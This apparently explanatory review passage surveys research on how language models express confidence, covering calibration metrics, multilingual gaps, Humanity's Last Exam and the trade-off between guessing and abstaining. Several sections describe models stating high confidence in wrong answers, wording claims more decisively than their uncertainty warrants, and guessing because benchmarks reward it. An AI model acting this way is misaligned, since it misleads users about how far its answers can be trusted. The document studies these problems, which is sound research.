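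Xiong and colleagues used eight sets of questions, mostly on reasoning: arithmetic, dates, counting objects, sports, law and business ethics. They asked for one answer and a confidence. The numbers were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the researchers suggest that models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. These are the averages over the eight sets:

| Model | ECE (points) | AUROC |
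|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0 | 51.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.1 | 52.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.6 | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7 | 55.1% |
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 62.7% |

The two sets of results are compatible. Tian and colleagues were comparing stated confidence with another measure, which was often worse, while Xiong and colleagues were comparing it with accuracy. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one guess on SciQ, they got an ECE of 20.1, close to the 18.0 that Xiong and colleagues found on average. (The scales may differ slightly, because Tian and colleagues put the word "squared" in parentheses when they define ECE.)

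Question difficulty explains much of the rest. A model that always claims about 90% confidence will look well calibrated on easy trivia and badly overconfident on hard arithmetic. Xiong and colleagues saw this within one test, the school math problems of GSM8K. When GPT-4 answered directly, its ECE was 31 points. When told to reason step by step, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer, which brought the ECE down to 6.4 points. Because the stated confidence was the same for every answer, a reader couldn't use it to tell which 6.4% were wrong.

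Asking for several guesses helped in both studies. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ECE averaged 17.8 points across five of their datasets when it listed several guesses, and 25.0 when it reasoned towards a single answer. Its AUROC was 65.2% with several guesses and 56.4% with one. A model that lists alternatives must leave some probability for them, which makes it harder to put 95% on its first answer.

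Tian and colleagues also report a measure called AUC, which averages the accuracy of the answers a reader would keep at each confidence threshold. GPT-4 scores as high as 0.96 on trivia. This measure is different from the AUROC that Xiong and colleagues used. If a model gets 90% of its answers right but assigns confidence at random, its AUC is about 0.9 and its AUROC is 0.5. A high AUC on easy questions therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence is lower when its answers are wrong.

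### Asking the same question several times

The studies do disagree about repeated answers. Tian and colleagues found that the share of answers that agreed was usually a worse guide than stated confidence. For Xiong and colleagues it was better. They had GPT-3.5 reason through each question five times and used the share of answers that matched as its confidence:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

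Here $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer under test, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the answer from run $i$, $M$ is the number of runs, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. On the school math problems, this measure had an AUROC of 92.7%, compared with 54.8% for the confidence the model stated after reasoning once. The gain was much smaller on law questions, where AUROC rose from 52.2% to 65.6%.

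The difference probably comes from the kind of mistake. A slip in arithmetic may happen in one run and not in the next, so wrong answers tend to differ. A misconception can produce the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal it. That would explain why the share of GPT-4's ten answers that agreed was so badly calibrated on common misconceptions.

### Reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers too

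In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning affects token probabilities. They gave the MMLU questions in English to seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open models. Each model answered once with only a letter and once after reasoning in at least three steps. Reasoning made all seven more accurate and more confident, but their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones.

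ECE got worse for five of the seven models, rising from 11 points to 28 for Llama 3.1 8B. It improved slightly for GPT-4o, from 13 to 11, because the model's accuracy rose as well. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked only at questions where a model chose the same letter both times. Reasoning couldn't change the accuracy on these questions, and ECE rose for every model, including GPT-4o (from 7 points to 9).

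This follows from how models produce text. When the model finally writes a letter, the reasoning that argues for that letter is already part of its input. The probability of the letter then mostly shows how well it fits the reasoning, and says little about whether the reasoning is sound. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r$ one possible line of reasoning, the chance that the model gives answer $a$ over many runs is

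$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

The probability read at the end of one run is only $P(a \mid q, r)$, the probability of the answer given the question and that run's reasoning. Suppose the model reaches B in 60 of 100 runs and C in the other 40, and each time assigns 99% to the letter it chose. Each run looks almost certain on its own. Repeating the question would reveal the split, which is probably why repetition worked so well on math problems.

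The final probability can still give some indication of whether an answer is correct. In one example from Fu and colleagues, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer and gave it 94%, while answers that followed correct reasoning got over 99%. But a reader would need to know that 94% is low for that model. The study measured token probabilities in models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether stated confidence in current reasoning models behaves the same way.

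### Does "fairly certain" always mean the same thing?

Tian and colleagues also had models choose a phrase from a fixed list, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases into percentages using either a survey of 123 people or the model's measured accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's ECE was 24.1 with the survey's percentages and 8.2 with the measured ones. GPT-4 used the phrases fairly consistently, but not as people understood them.

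If that consistency held everywhere, developers could measure each phrase once and translate it into a percentage for readers. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether it holds in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They had seven models use epistemic markers such as "fairly certain" when answering questions from seven English datasets, which covered common sense, school math, medicine and law. For each marker, they calculated the percentage of answers containing it that were correct, and checked whether this percentage stayed the same on other questions.

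The models' confidence markers mostly matched their accuracy on new questions from the same dataset, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.2 points. On other datasets the error rose to 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points when the models stated their confidence as a number. GPT-4o was best calibrated when it stated a number, with an error of 7.6 points, compared with 8.6 for markers on the same dataset and 11.8 for markers on other datasets.

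Even the order of the markers by accuracy changed between sets of questions. For example, "fairly certain" answers might be right more often than "likely" ones on medical questions but less often on legal questions. Liu and colleagues measured the consistency of the order with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.21, and the best model reached only 0.37. Stronger models were generally more consistent, but seven models are too few to say how far that trend continues.

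The accuracy of answers containing a given marker tended to follow the model's overall accuracy on the dataset. Answers with the same marker could therefore be right 90% of the time on an easy test and 60% on a hard one. Liu and colleagues studied only English, but switching languages could have the same effect if it makes the questions harder and the model keeps using its usual markers.

A phrase can also misrepresent how sure the model is. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls a reply faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's confidence in it. One example reply states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." That reply is faithful if the model is less sure of the year.

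A model can be faithful without being calibrated. For example, a model that gives the same wrong year in every run and states it flatly is faithful but overconfident. If it gives 1961 in half of the runs and other years in the rest, a flat "He was born in 1961" is unfaithful, even though it is correct. Nobody can detect unfaithfulness from one reply, so researchers have to compare the wording with repeated answers or token probabilities.

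### Humanity's Last Exam

Many of these results come from outdated models, on questions that are easy for current ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much harder. Its 2,500 questions, which had to be in clear English, come from nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. Each model is prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, then grades the answer and extracts the score. If the first model gives no score, o3-mini records 100%, as if the first model were completely certain.

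The exam uses a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of ECE. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs that adopted the same measure, gives the formula:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for ECE, where $N$ is the number of answers and $K$ is the number of bins. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. If half of the answers are in bins with no gap and half are in bins with a 40-point gap, the ECE is 20 points and the RMS error is about 28.

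When the benchmark launched in January 2025, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89%. The most accurate of the eight models, o3-mini, got 13.4% right with an error of 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error, 73%. These models stated high confidence even though most of their answers were wrong.

The way Phan and colleagues chose the questions makes these errors look worse. They tried each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, and rejected questions with short written answers if any of the models got them right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. A test made only of the 200 it got wrong would give it a calibration error of 80 points. Selection can't easily explain all of the errors, because Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 weren't used for filtering and still had errors of 87% and 73%. But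 questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too. The launch results show that models didn't lower their confidence enough on unusually hard questions, but they provide little evidence about calibration on the questions people normally ask.

Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions and answers. *HLE-Verified* (February 2026) corrected many of the flawed ones and tested newer models. The table shows calibration errors (%) before and after the corrections, for the whole exam and for the corrected questions alone.

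| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 36 | 63 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 46 | 70 | 28 |
| Grok-4.1 | 73 | 63 | 83 | 47 |

Bad answer keys accounted for 9 or 10 points of each model's calibration error on the whole exam. The remaining errors are well below those at the exam's launch, but the newer models may be more accurate without being less confident. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, its calibration error falls from 85 points to 50 when its accuracy rises from 5% to 40%.

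A model with low calibration error isn't necessarily useful, either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could get every answer wrong, give each 0% confidence, and have no calibration error. For many purposes it would be better for such a model not to answer, especially when users ignore warnings about low confidence.

### Calibration in mid-2026

*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), a broader test, compared 15 models with one human tester. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of its answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of any model, 0.103. The human got 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, about as good as the best models. The Brier score penalizes both wrong answers and poorly judged confidence, so although one person can't represent people in general, the result shows that someone can make more mistakes than a model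 and be as good at judging how confident to be in their answers.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score of a program that picks one of four options at random and states 25% confidence each time ($0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$).

The largest calibration gaps came from underconfidence on questions that the test's designers considered unknowable. The models stated 25% confidence, which is appropriate for a guess, but they were right much more often than that.

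## Is confidence less reliable in other languages?

In the models researchers have compared, confidence is usually a less reliable sign of a correct answer in other languages than in English. It is less clear whether that confidence is too high or too low, because the same model can look underconfident when it picks from a list of options and overconfident when it writes its own answer.

### Findings from 2022 and 2023

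According to Zhou and colleagues, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues first established the problem in 2022. They found that mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models older than today's chatbots, were poorly calibrated, especially in low-resource languages such as Swahili.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) looked at how sure GPT-3.5 sounded in six languages. They translated 1,000 English trivia questions with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the translations. The same speakers then judged whether each reply was correct and whether it sounded confident, sounded unsure or admitted not knowing. The table shows the percentage of replies in each language that sounded confident and the percentage that were correct.

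| Language | Sounded confident | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.0 | 83.1 |
| German | 99.0 | 77.7 |
| Dutch | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| Spanish | 97.9 | 70.0 |
| Hindi | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| Amharic | 27.8 | 0.5 |

The model's answers sounded as confident in Hindi as in English, though about seven in eight of the Hindi answers were wrong. The annotator couldn't understand 72% of the Amharic replies, so the low confidence figure for Amharic doesn't show that the model was more cautious in that language.

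GPT-3.5 could answer more questions correctly than its Hindi replies suggest. It answered 18.9% of the Hindi questions in English, and 44% of those answers were right. Only about 13% of all its replies were right, so its accuracy when it didn't switch to English must have been about 5%, even though its wording was equally confident in both cases.

The token probabilities did contain some warning. Krause and colleagues compared correctness with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the wording of an answer is to the model. They found a weak to moderate correlation in every language except Hindi, where a warning would have been very useful. (The correlation was strongest in Amharic, but the model got fewer than ten Amharic questions right.)

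The study used one annotator per language and counted unhedged statements as confident. Most models don't hedge unless asked, so these results describe GPT-3.5's default tone, not the best confidence estimate it could have given.

### Three kinds of confidence in five languages

In *MLINGCONF*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured models' confidence in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai in three ways: token probability, P(True) (the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true) and stated confidence.

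Their general questions came from four English datasets on trivia, school math, common sense and science. GPT-4 translated them, then compared the five versions of each question in pairs and flagged pairs that differed in meaning. The researchers dropped any question with more than two of its ten pairs flagged. This removed 38% of the trivia questions but only one of the 1,319 math problems. The remaining trivia may therefore be easier to translate, and perhaps to answer, than what people normally ask. Linguists checked 50 translations from each dataset and found 94% to 100% of them accurate.

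The table averages the results over the four datasets and the three kinds of confidence. ECE is in points.

| Language | GPT-3.5, ECE | GPT-3.5, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.0 | 68.7% | 22.8 | 67.3% |
| French | 29.8 | 68.1% | 22.6 | 63.7% |
| Chinese | 29.7 | 67.9% | 33.6 | 65.1% |
| Japanese | 30.8 | 70.8% | 34.1 | 68.0% |
| Thai | 41.1 | 67.9% | 34.8 | 66.9% |

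GPT-3.5 was clearly best calibrated in English and worst in Thai, the only language of the five that isn't high-resource. Llama 3.1 was as well calibrated in French as in English. Discrimination varied little by language in either model. A Thai speaker could therefore rank GPT-3.5's answers by confidence about as well as an English speaker could, but would be more misled by the percentages.

Judged on stated confidence alone, English isn't always the most reliable language. GPT-3.5's ECE rose from 19.0 points in English to 26.5 in French and 36.7 in Thai. But Llama 3.1's stated confidence matched its accuracy better in French, with an ECE of 27.4, than in English (31.8) or Thai (38.2). Most of the difference between French and English comes from the math problems, where Llama 3.1's ECE was 50 points in English and 35 in both French and Thai.

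### Questions about one culture

Translated trivia questions are usually about topics that English-language text covers well. To test topics it covers less well, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 write five sets of 200 questions about society, history and geography. One set covered Britain and the United States, and the other four covered France, China, Japan and Thailand. They translated each set into the other four languages and kept 857 questions after the same check for mismatches.

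On these questions, Llama 3.1's token probabilities were generally most reliable when the question was in the language of the culture it was about, such as Japanese for Japanese history. The model's accuracy also improved noticeably. The pattern was weaker for P(True) and stated confidence. Xue and colleagues suggest that the pattern is strongest for token probabilities because they come directly from the text the model learned from, and text about Japan is mostly in Japanese.

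They turned this into a procedure in which the model first identifies which culture a question belongs to, then answers in that culture's language. With this procedure, Llama 3.1 got 79.5% of the questions right, with an ECE of 10.3 points. Asking every question in the single best language gave 77.7% and 12.2 points, and using the worst language gave 35.2% and 40.7 points. Choosing a language for each question was therefore only slightly better than always using the best one, but much better than always using the worst.

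GPT-4 could only write questions about facts it had learned, which probably leaves out a lot of local knowledge. A question about a village festival in northern Thailand might show a larger advantage for Thai, or the model might get it wrong in every language.

### Eight model families

Zhou and colleagues covered many more languages and models. They used 1,000 questions per language from MMMLU, in English and 14 other languages. They also used 400 per language from Belebele, the reading test in 122 language variants. People translated both tests. The eight main models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt included eight solved examples in the language of the question, and a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. The table shows the results on MMMLU, averaged over the languages other than English.

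| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Phi-4 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya Expanse | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8% | 63.7% |
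| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7% | 56.4% |

AUROC fell for all eight models, by 6 to 16 points. ECE rose for all but Olmo 3, which was already badly calibrated in English and had little room to get worse.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times to get 95% confidence intervals. For AUROC, the English and non-English intervals overlapped only for Olmo 3. For ECE, they overlapped for three of the eight models, so the small rise for Qwen3 may not be real.

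A lower AUROC makes it harder to use confidence to filter out wrong answers. In English, Llama 3.1's average confidence was 68% on right answers and 44% on wrong ones, so a reader could filter out many wrong answers by setting a threshold between the two. In the other languages, the averages were 38% and 32%, a gap of only 6 points.

The Brier score, where lower is better, supports this. If Llama 3.1 had given every English answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy in English, it would have scored 0.237, but its actual confidence scored 0.176. In the other 14 languages, the same approach would have averaged 0.234, and its actual confidence averaged 0.230. Taken at face value, its confidence outside English was hardly more useful than knowing its overall accuracy in each language.

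Xue and colleagues tested the same Llama model and found almost no change in AUROC between languages. Their results differ from Zhou and colleagues' even when both use only token probabilities. Xue and colleagues found an AUROC of 74.9% in English and 77.2% in Japanese, while Zhou and colleagues found 80.4% and 61.7%. The difference must come from the questions or the scoring. AUROC is higher on a test that mixes very easy questions with impossible ones, because the two are easy to tell apart, and the trivia and science sets may have more of this mix than MMMLU's academic questions. Neither paper tests this explanation.

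### Languages with less text

Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's results on Belebele with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl. The model's confidence tended to be more reliable in languages with a larger share. That share had a rank correlation of 0.66 with AUROC and −0.59 with the Brier score, where lower is better. The correlation with AUROC is better evidence about confidence, because the Brier score partly reflects accuracy, which also tends to be lower in languages with little text.

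They don't report such a correlation for ECE, and the results for individual languages show why we shouldn't expect one. Llama 3.1 had an ECE of only 2.1 points in Lao and 4.4 in Yoruba, compared with 4.0 in English and 24 or more in Chinese. But it answered only 32.5% of the Lao questions and 31.2% of the Yoruba ones correctly, on a test where guessing gives 25%. Its ECE was low because it was close to guessing and assigned its answers similarly low probabilities. Those probabilities were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 60% in both languages.

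Training on more languages may help. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on text in 29 languages and Qwen3 on text in 119. The difference in ECE between English and other languages was 5.5 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.6 for Qwen3. Zhou and colleagues treat the pair as a partial control for model quality. The control is only partial because Qwen3 was trained on twice as much text and was also better calibrated in English.

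### A problem with the calibration figures

Llama 3.1's results in Chinese are hard to reconcile. It got 23.1% of the MMMLU questions right, with an average confidence of 23.2%, which looks like near-perfect calibration. Its Brier score of 0.196 is plausible, since a constant confidence of 23% would give 0.178. But its ECE was 41.9 points, the worst of any language.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's accuracy in Chinese falling below chance. They argue that the Brier score rewards low confidence on answers that are mostly wrong, while ECE measures mismatches within each group of answers with similar confidence. This doesn't explain an ECE of 42. When average confidence equals accuracy, an ECE that high requires large groups of overconfident and underconfident answers that cancel out. So few answers were right that nearly all the right ones would have needed confidence close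 to zero, but their confidence averaged 22%.

Mistral's results in Bengali show that the ECE is the odd figure. The model got only 0.1% of the questions right. When almost every answer is wrong, the Brier score is just the average squared confidence:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^2 \approx 0.117$$

The average confidence can't be higher than 0.34, the square root of 0.117. Since accuracy was almost zero, ordinary ECE would be at most about 34 points, but the paper reports 49.7.

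One possible cause is that the calculation gave all ten confidence bins equal weight, however few answers they held. If every answer is wrong, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from about 5 points in the lowest bin to 95 in the highest, and averages 50. That would fit Mistral in Bengali, and also the 7B DeepSeek model in Korean, where accuracy was 1.1% and ECE was 49.1. This is only a guess, because Zhou and colleagues cite the standard definition. If it is right, a few answers with unusual confidence could count as much as hundreds of typical ones, and the MMMLU figures would overstate the problem in some languages. The Belebele figures don't show the same contradiction.

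A cruder measure avoids the bins altogether. Llama 3.1's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.5 points in English and 6.7 points in the other languages taken together. By this measure, it is still worse outside English, but by less than the fivefold difference in ECE. (Overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out in an average, so the true difference may be larger.)

The near-zero scores are a separate problem. Mistral's 0.1% in Bengali is far below what guessing would give, which probably means that its most likely next token was often not an option letter. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is no better than chance, but their averages include those languages. For the six models with results by language, the averages change as follows when languages with accuracy below 25% are left out:

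| Model | Languages left out | Rise in ECE, before | Rise in ECE, after | Fall in AUROC, before | Fall in AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 4 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Mistral | 7 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| Aya Expanse | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

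Most of Mistral's rise in ECE disappears. The fall in AUROC, which doesn't use bins, gets smaller but remains for all six models. That makes weaker discrimination the study's best-supported finding, although its abstract emphasizes the rise in ECE.

Llama 3.1's confidence was also more reliable in English when Zhou and colleagues scored it differently. They had the model write its answer and used the probability of the letter it wrote as its confidence, on 200 questions per language. ECE was then 6.7 points in English and 12.2 in other languages, a much smaller difference than before. AUROC was 76% in English and 50% in the other languages, which is no better than guessing. But the model's accuracy in those languages was only 27%, so it had little knowledge for its confidence to reflect.

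Llama 3.1 70B was no better calibrated than the smaller 8B version. Its ECE on MMMLU, averaged over all 15 languages, was 23.5 points, compared with 22.4 for the 8B model. But both are far behind current models in their knowledge of other languages. Llama 3.1 8B got 61% of the questions right in English and 27% in Yoruba, whereas the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.2 is almost the same in both, so the size of these calibration errors doesn't carry over to such newer models.

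### Too confident or not confident enough?

On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 was underconfident in most languages. Its average confidence was 19 percentage points below its accuracy in Japanese, 11 in Korean and 10 in Italian, though the two were almost equal in Swahili and Bengali. Outside English, 79% of its right answers had a confidence below 50%, compared with 26% in English.

Aya Expanse, which Cohere built to work in many languages, was instead overconfident. Its average confidence on MMMLU was 77%, but it got only 49% of the questions right. It was also overconfident in English. Zhou and colleagues think Llama's developers focused their post-training on English, while Aya's focused on covering many languages and gave calibration less attention.

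Some of Llama's underconfidence may come from how the researchers measured it. If the probabilities of the four answer letters added up to 100%, the highest would be at least 25%. But Llama's confidence averaged 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese, so some of the probability must have gone to other tokens, such as words that could open a sentence. If the model gave 30% to B, 5% to each of the other letters and 55% to such words, its measured confidence would be 30%, even though B was six times as likely as any other letter.

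When Llama 3.1 had to write its own answers, it was overconfident. Zhou and colleagues gave it 500 questions in each of seven languages from MKQA, a set of open factual questions, and asked how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 9. They report accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. If the errors are all overconfidence, then

$$\text{average confidence} = \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

which gives the last column of this table.

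| Language | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0% | 26.9 | 79% |
| French | 43.2% | 32.3 | 76% |
| German | 43.0% | 31.2 | 74% |
| Spanish | 42.8% | 31.0 | 74% |
| Russian | 26.4% | 49.0 | 75% |
| Thai | 24.0% | 47.2 | 71% |
| Japanese | 18.4% | 55.7 | 74% |

The assumption is safe for the lower rows. Confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence can't add more to ECE than the model's accuracy. In Japanese, it could explain at most 18 of the 56 points of ECE. The model apparently stated an average confidence of about 75% in every language, while its accuracy fell by almost two thirds.

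Token probabilities behaved the same way on these questions, with the same calculation giving an average between 64% and 69% in all seven languages. On math problems, the average was 84% to 87% in every language, although accuracy ranged from 66% in English to 14% in Bengali. Stated confidence did fall on the math problems, from about 78% in English to 44% in Bengali by the same calculation. That is a drop of 34 points, compared with 52 for accuracy.

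P(True) was an exception. On the math problems, its ECE was 11 points in English and averaged 12.6 in the other languages. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because they always asked in English whether the answer was true, so the model responded more to the English prompt than to the answer.

The MKQA results probably exaggerate overconfidence somewhat, because an automatic check marked an answer as right only if it contained one of the listed answers or was contained in one. A correct Japanese answer that spelled a foreign name differently from the list would count as a confident mistake. Spelling differences can't explain the overconfidence on Bengali math problems, where the answers are numbers.

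So models can be either underconfident or overconfident outside English. The underconfidence appears in the probabilities of option letters, which ordinary users never see. In free answers, which are much closer to normal use, Llama 3.1 was overconfident in its token probabilities and in the numbers it stated, just as GPT-3.5 was in its wording. A developer who saw only the multiple-choice results might raise the model's confidence outside English, which would make its free answers more overconfident.

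### Confidence in other tasks

Stated confidence can also be informative outside English on tasks that have no short right answer. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) had models rate the difficulty of texts in English, French, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Greek, and state from 1 to 9 how confident they were that human raters would agree. In 10 of 11 datasets, the most confident quarter of ratings correlated better with human judgment than the least confident quarter. The correlation was higher by an average of 0.167 across the datasets. The exception was Greek history textbooks, where the model's ratings were poor in general.

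This shows that the confidence could rank answers within a language, but not that it was calibrated or equally good in every language. Grossman and Chen used Llama 70B for English and Aya 32B for the other languages, so any difference between their English and French results could be due to the models.

Translation allows a more detailed test, because people can mark exactly which words are wrong. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, used translations by Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, in which human annotators had marked the errors. They asked each model how confident it was in individual words of its own translations, without telling it that the translations were its own.

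A model often splits its probability between equally correct synonyms, which makes token probability a weaker measure of confidence here. A confidence level that the model states as a number doesn't have this problem.

Neither kind of confidence was good at finding mistakes. Marashian and colleagues scored each method with F1, which combines the share of real errors the method finds with the share of its warnings that are justified. A perfect score is 1. The averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random labels. For Llama, asking for a phrase such as "fairly certain" about each word worked best, at 0.17, while token probability scored 0.12. For Aya, asking for these phrases beat only random labels.

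Calibration depended more on how the researchers asked for confidence than on the language. When Llama gave a number for each word, its ECE was between 21 and 26 points in all five languages. When it chose from six phrases, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", its ECE was between 8 and 11. Llama's confidence was generally too low, however the researchers measured it. Most words in a translation are right, so a model can easily be underconfident on this task. A model could also get a low ECE by giving every word the same high confidence, so a low ECE is a weak achievement. All the translations were out of English, so the results don't show whether confidence would be better for translations into English.

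Marashian and colleagues also compared token probabilities with stated confidence and found little to no correlation between them. In this task, at least, a researcher who finds that a model's token probabilities are reliable in Hindi has learned almost nothing about the confidence scores it would give a Hindi speaker.

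## Do models admit ignorance in every language?

When a model doesn't know the answer, the most useful reply is "I don't know". GPT-3.5 rarely gave that reply in 2023. In the trivia test by Krause and colleagues, it sounded confident on every question it got wrong in Hindi and on at least 94% of those it got wrong in English. Newer models abstain much more, and a recent one apparently abstained on more than half of the questions in one multilingual test. But abstaining often helps only if the model abstains on the questions it would have got wrong.

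### When guessing pays

Tests of abstention sort replies into three groups: correct, incorrect and unsure. If $C$, $W$ and $U$ are their shares of all questions, three figures are useful:

- $C/(C+W)$ is the accuracy of the answers the model attempted.
- $W/(W+U)$ is the share of its failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting doubt.
- $C-W$ is the net score, which Anthropic uses as its main measure of factual honesty.

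How often a model should abstain depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the model's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds $t$ and abstain otherwise. The threshold $t$ is 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with 3 points, and 90% with 9 points.

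Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so $t$ is zero and any guess with some chance of being right is better than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep making things up. For example, if two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and one answers "I don't know" to the other 40 while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right, the second scores 64 and the first scores 60.

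| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

Ordinary leaderboards rank a model that guesses above one that admits ignorance, so developers who train their models to rank well end up rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the confidence threshold $t$ in their instructions, so that a model could decide whether an answer is worth the risk.

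Their argument shows that developers have an incentive to produce models that guess. It doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from that incentive, since a model can also guess wrongly because it is overconfident.

Multiple-choice tests strengthen the incentive to guess, because even blind guesses earn points. With four options, a penalty of a third of a point for each wrong answer would cancel that advantage. The Global-MMLU scores that developers publish for dozens of languages count only right answers, so a model that guessed on every Yoruba question it couldn't answer would score higher than one that said it didn't know.

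### More answers and more mistakes

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, has factual questions on 42 economically important topics. A model has to answer from memory, without searching the web. Anthropic uses the net score, which subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 justifies this choice on the grounds that a model can raise its share of right answers just by guessing every time. Kalai and colleagues give much the same reason.

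On the public part of the test, Anthropic reported a net score of 49 points for Claude Opus 5 in July and 57 points for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 but above every other Claude model. A net score alone doesn't show how often a model abstains. Mythos 5.1 could have reached 57 points by answering 57% of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering 78.5% correctly and 21.5% incorrectly without ever abstaining.

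Opus 5 got 11% more right answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 6% more wrong ones. If both figures are percentage points of all questions, its abstentions fell by 17 points, about 65% of the additional answers were right ($11/17$), and its net score rose by 5 points ($11 - 6$). With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the score would have fallen by 7 points ($11 - 3 \times 6$). Whether Opus 5 is an improvement therefore depends on how much a user minds wrong answers. Anthropic also noticed a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

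Mythos 5.1 went further in this direction, abstaining less than Mythos 5 and giving more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same. Under this scoring, answering is worth the same as abstaining when half of the answers are right, so about half of the additional answers must have been right. Someone who would rather look a fact up than be misled would still be better off with Mythos 5.

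Longer reasoning had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic set it to a higher effort level, it got more questions right on factual tests, but its wrong answers increased at least as much and its net score fell. The extra reasoning apparently led it to answer some questions on which it would otherwise have admitted ignorance.

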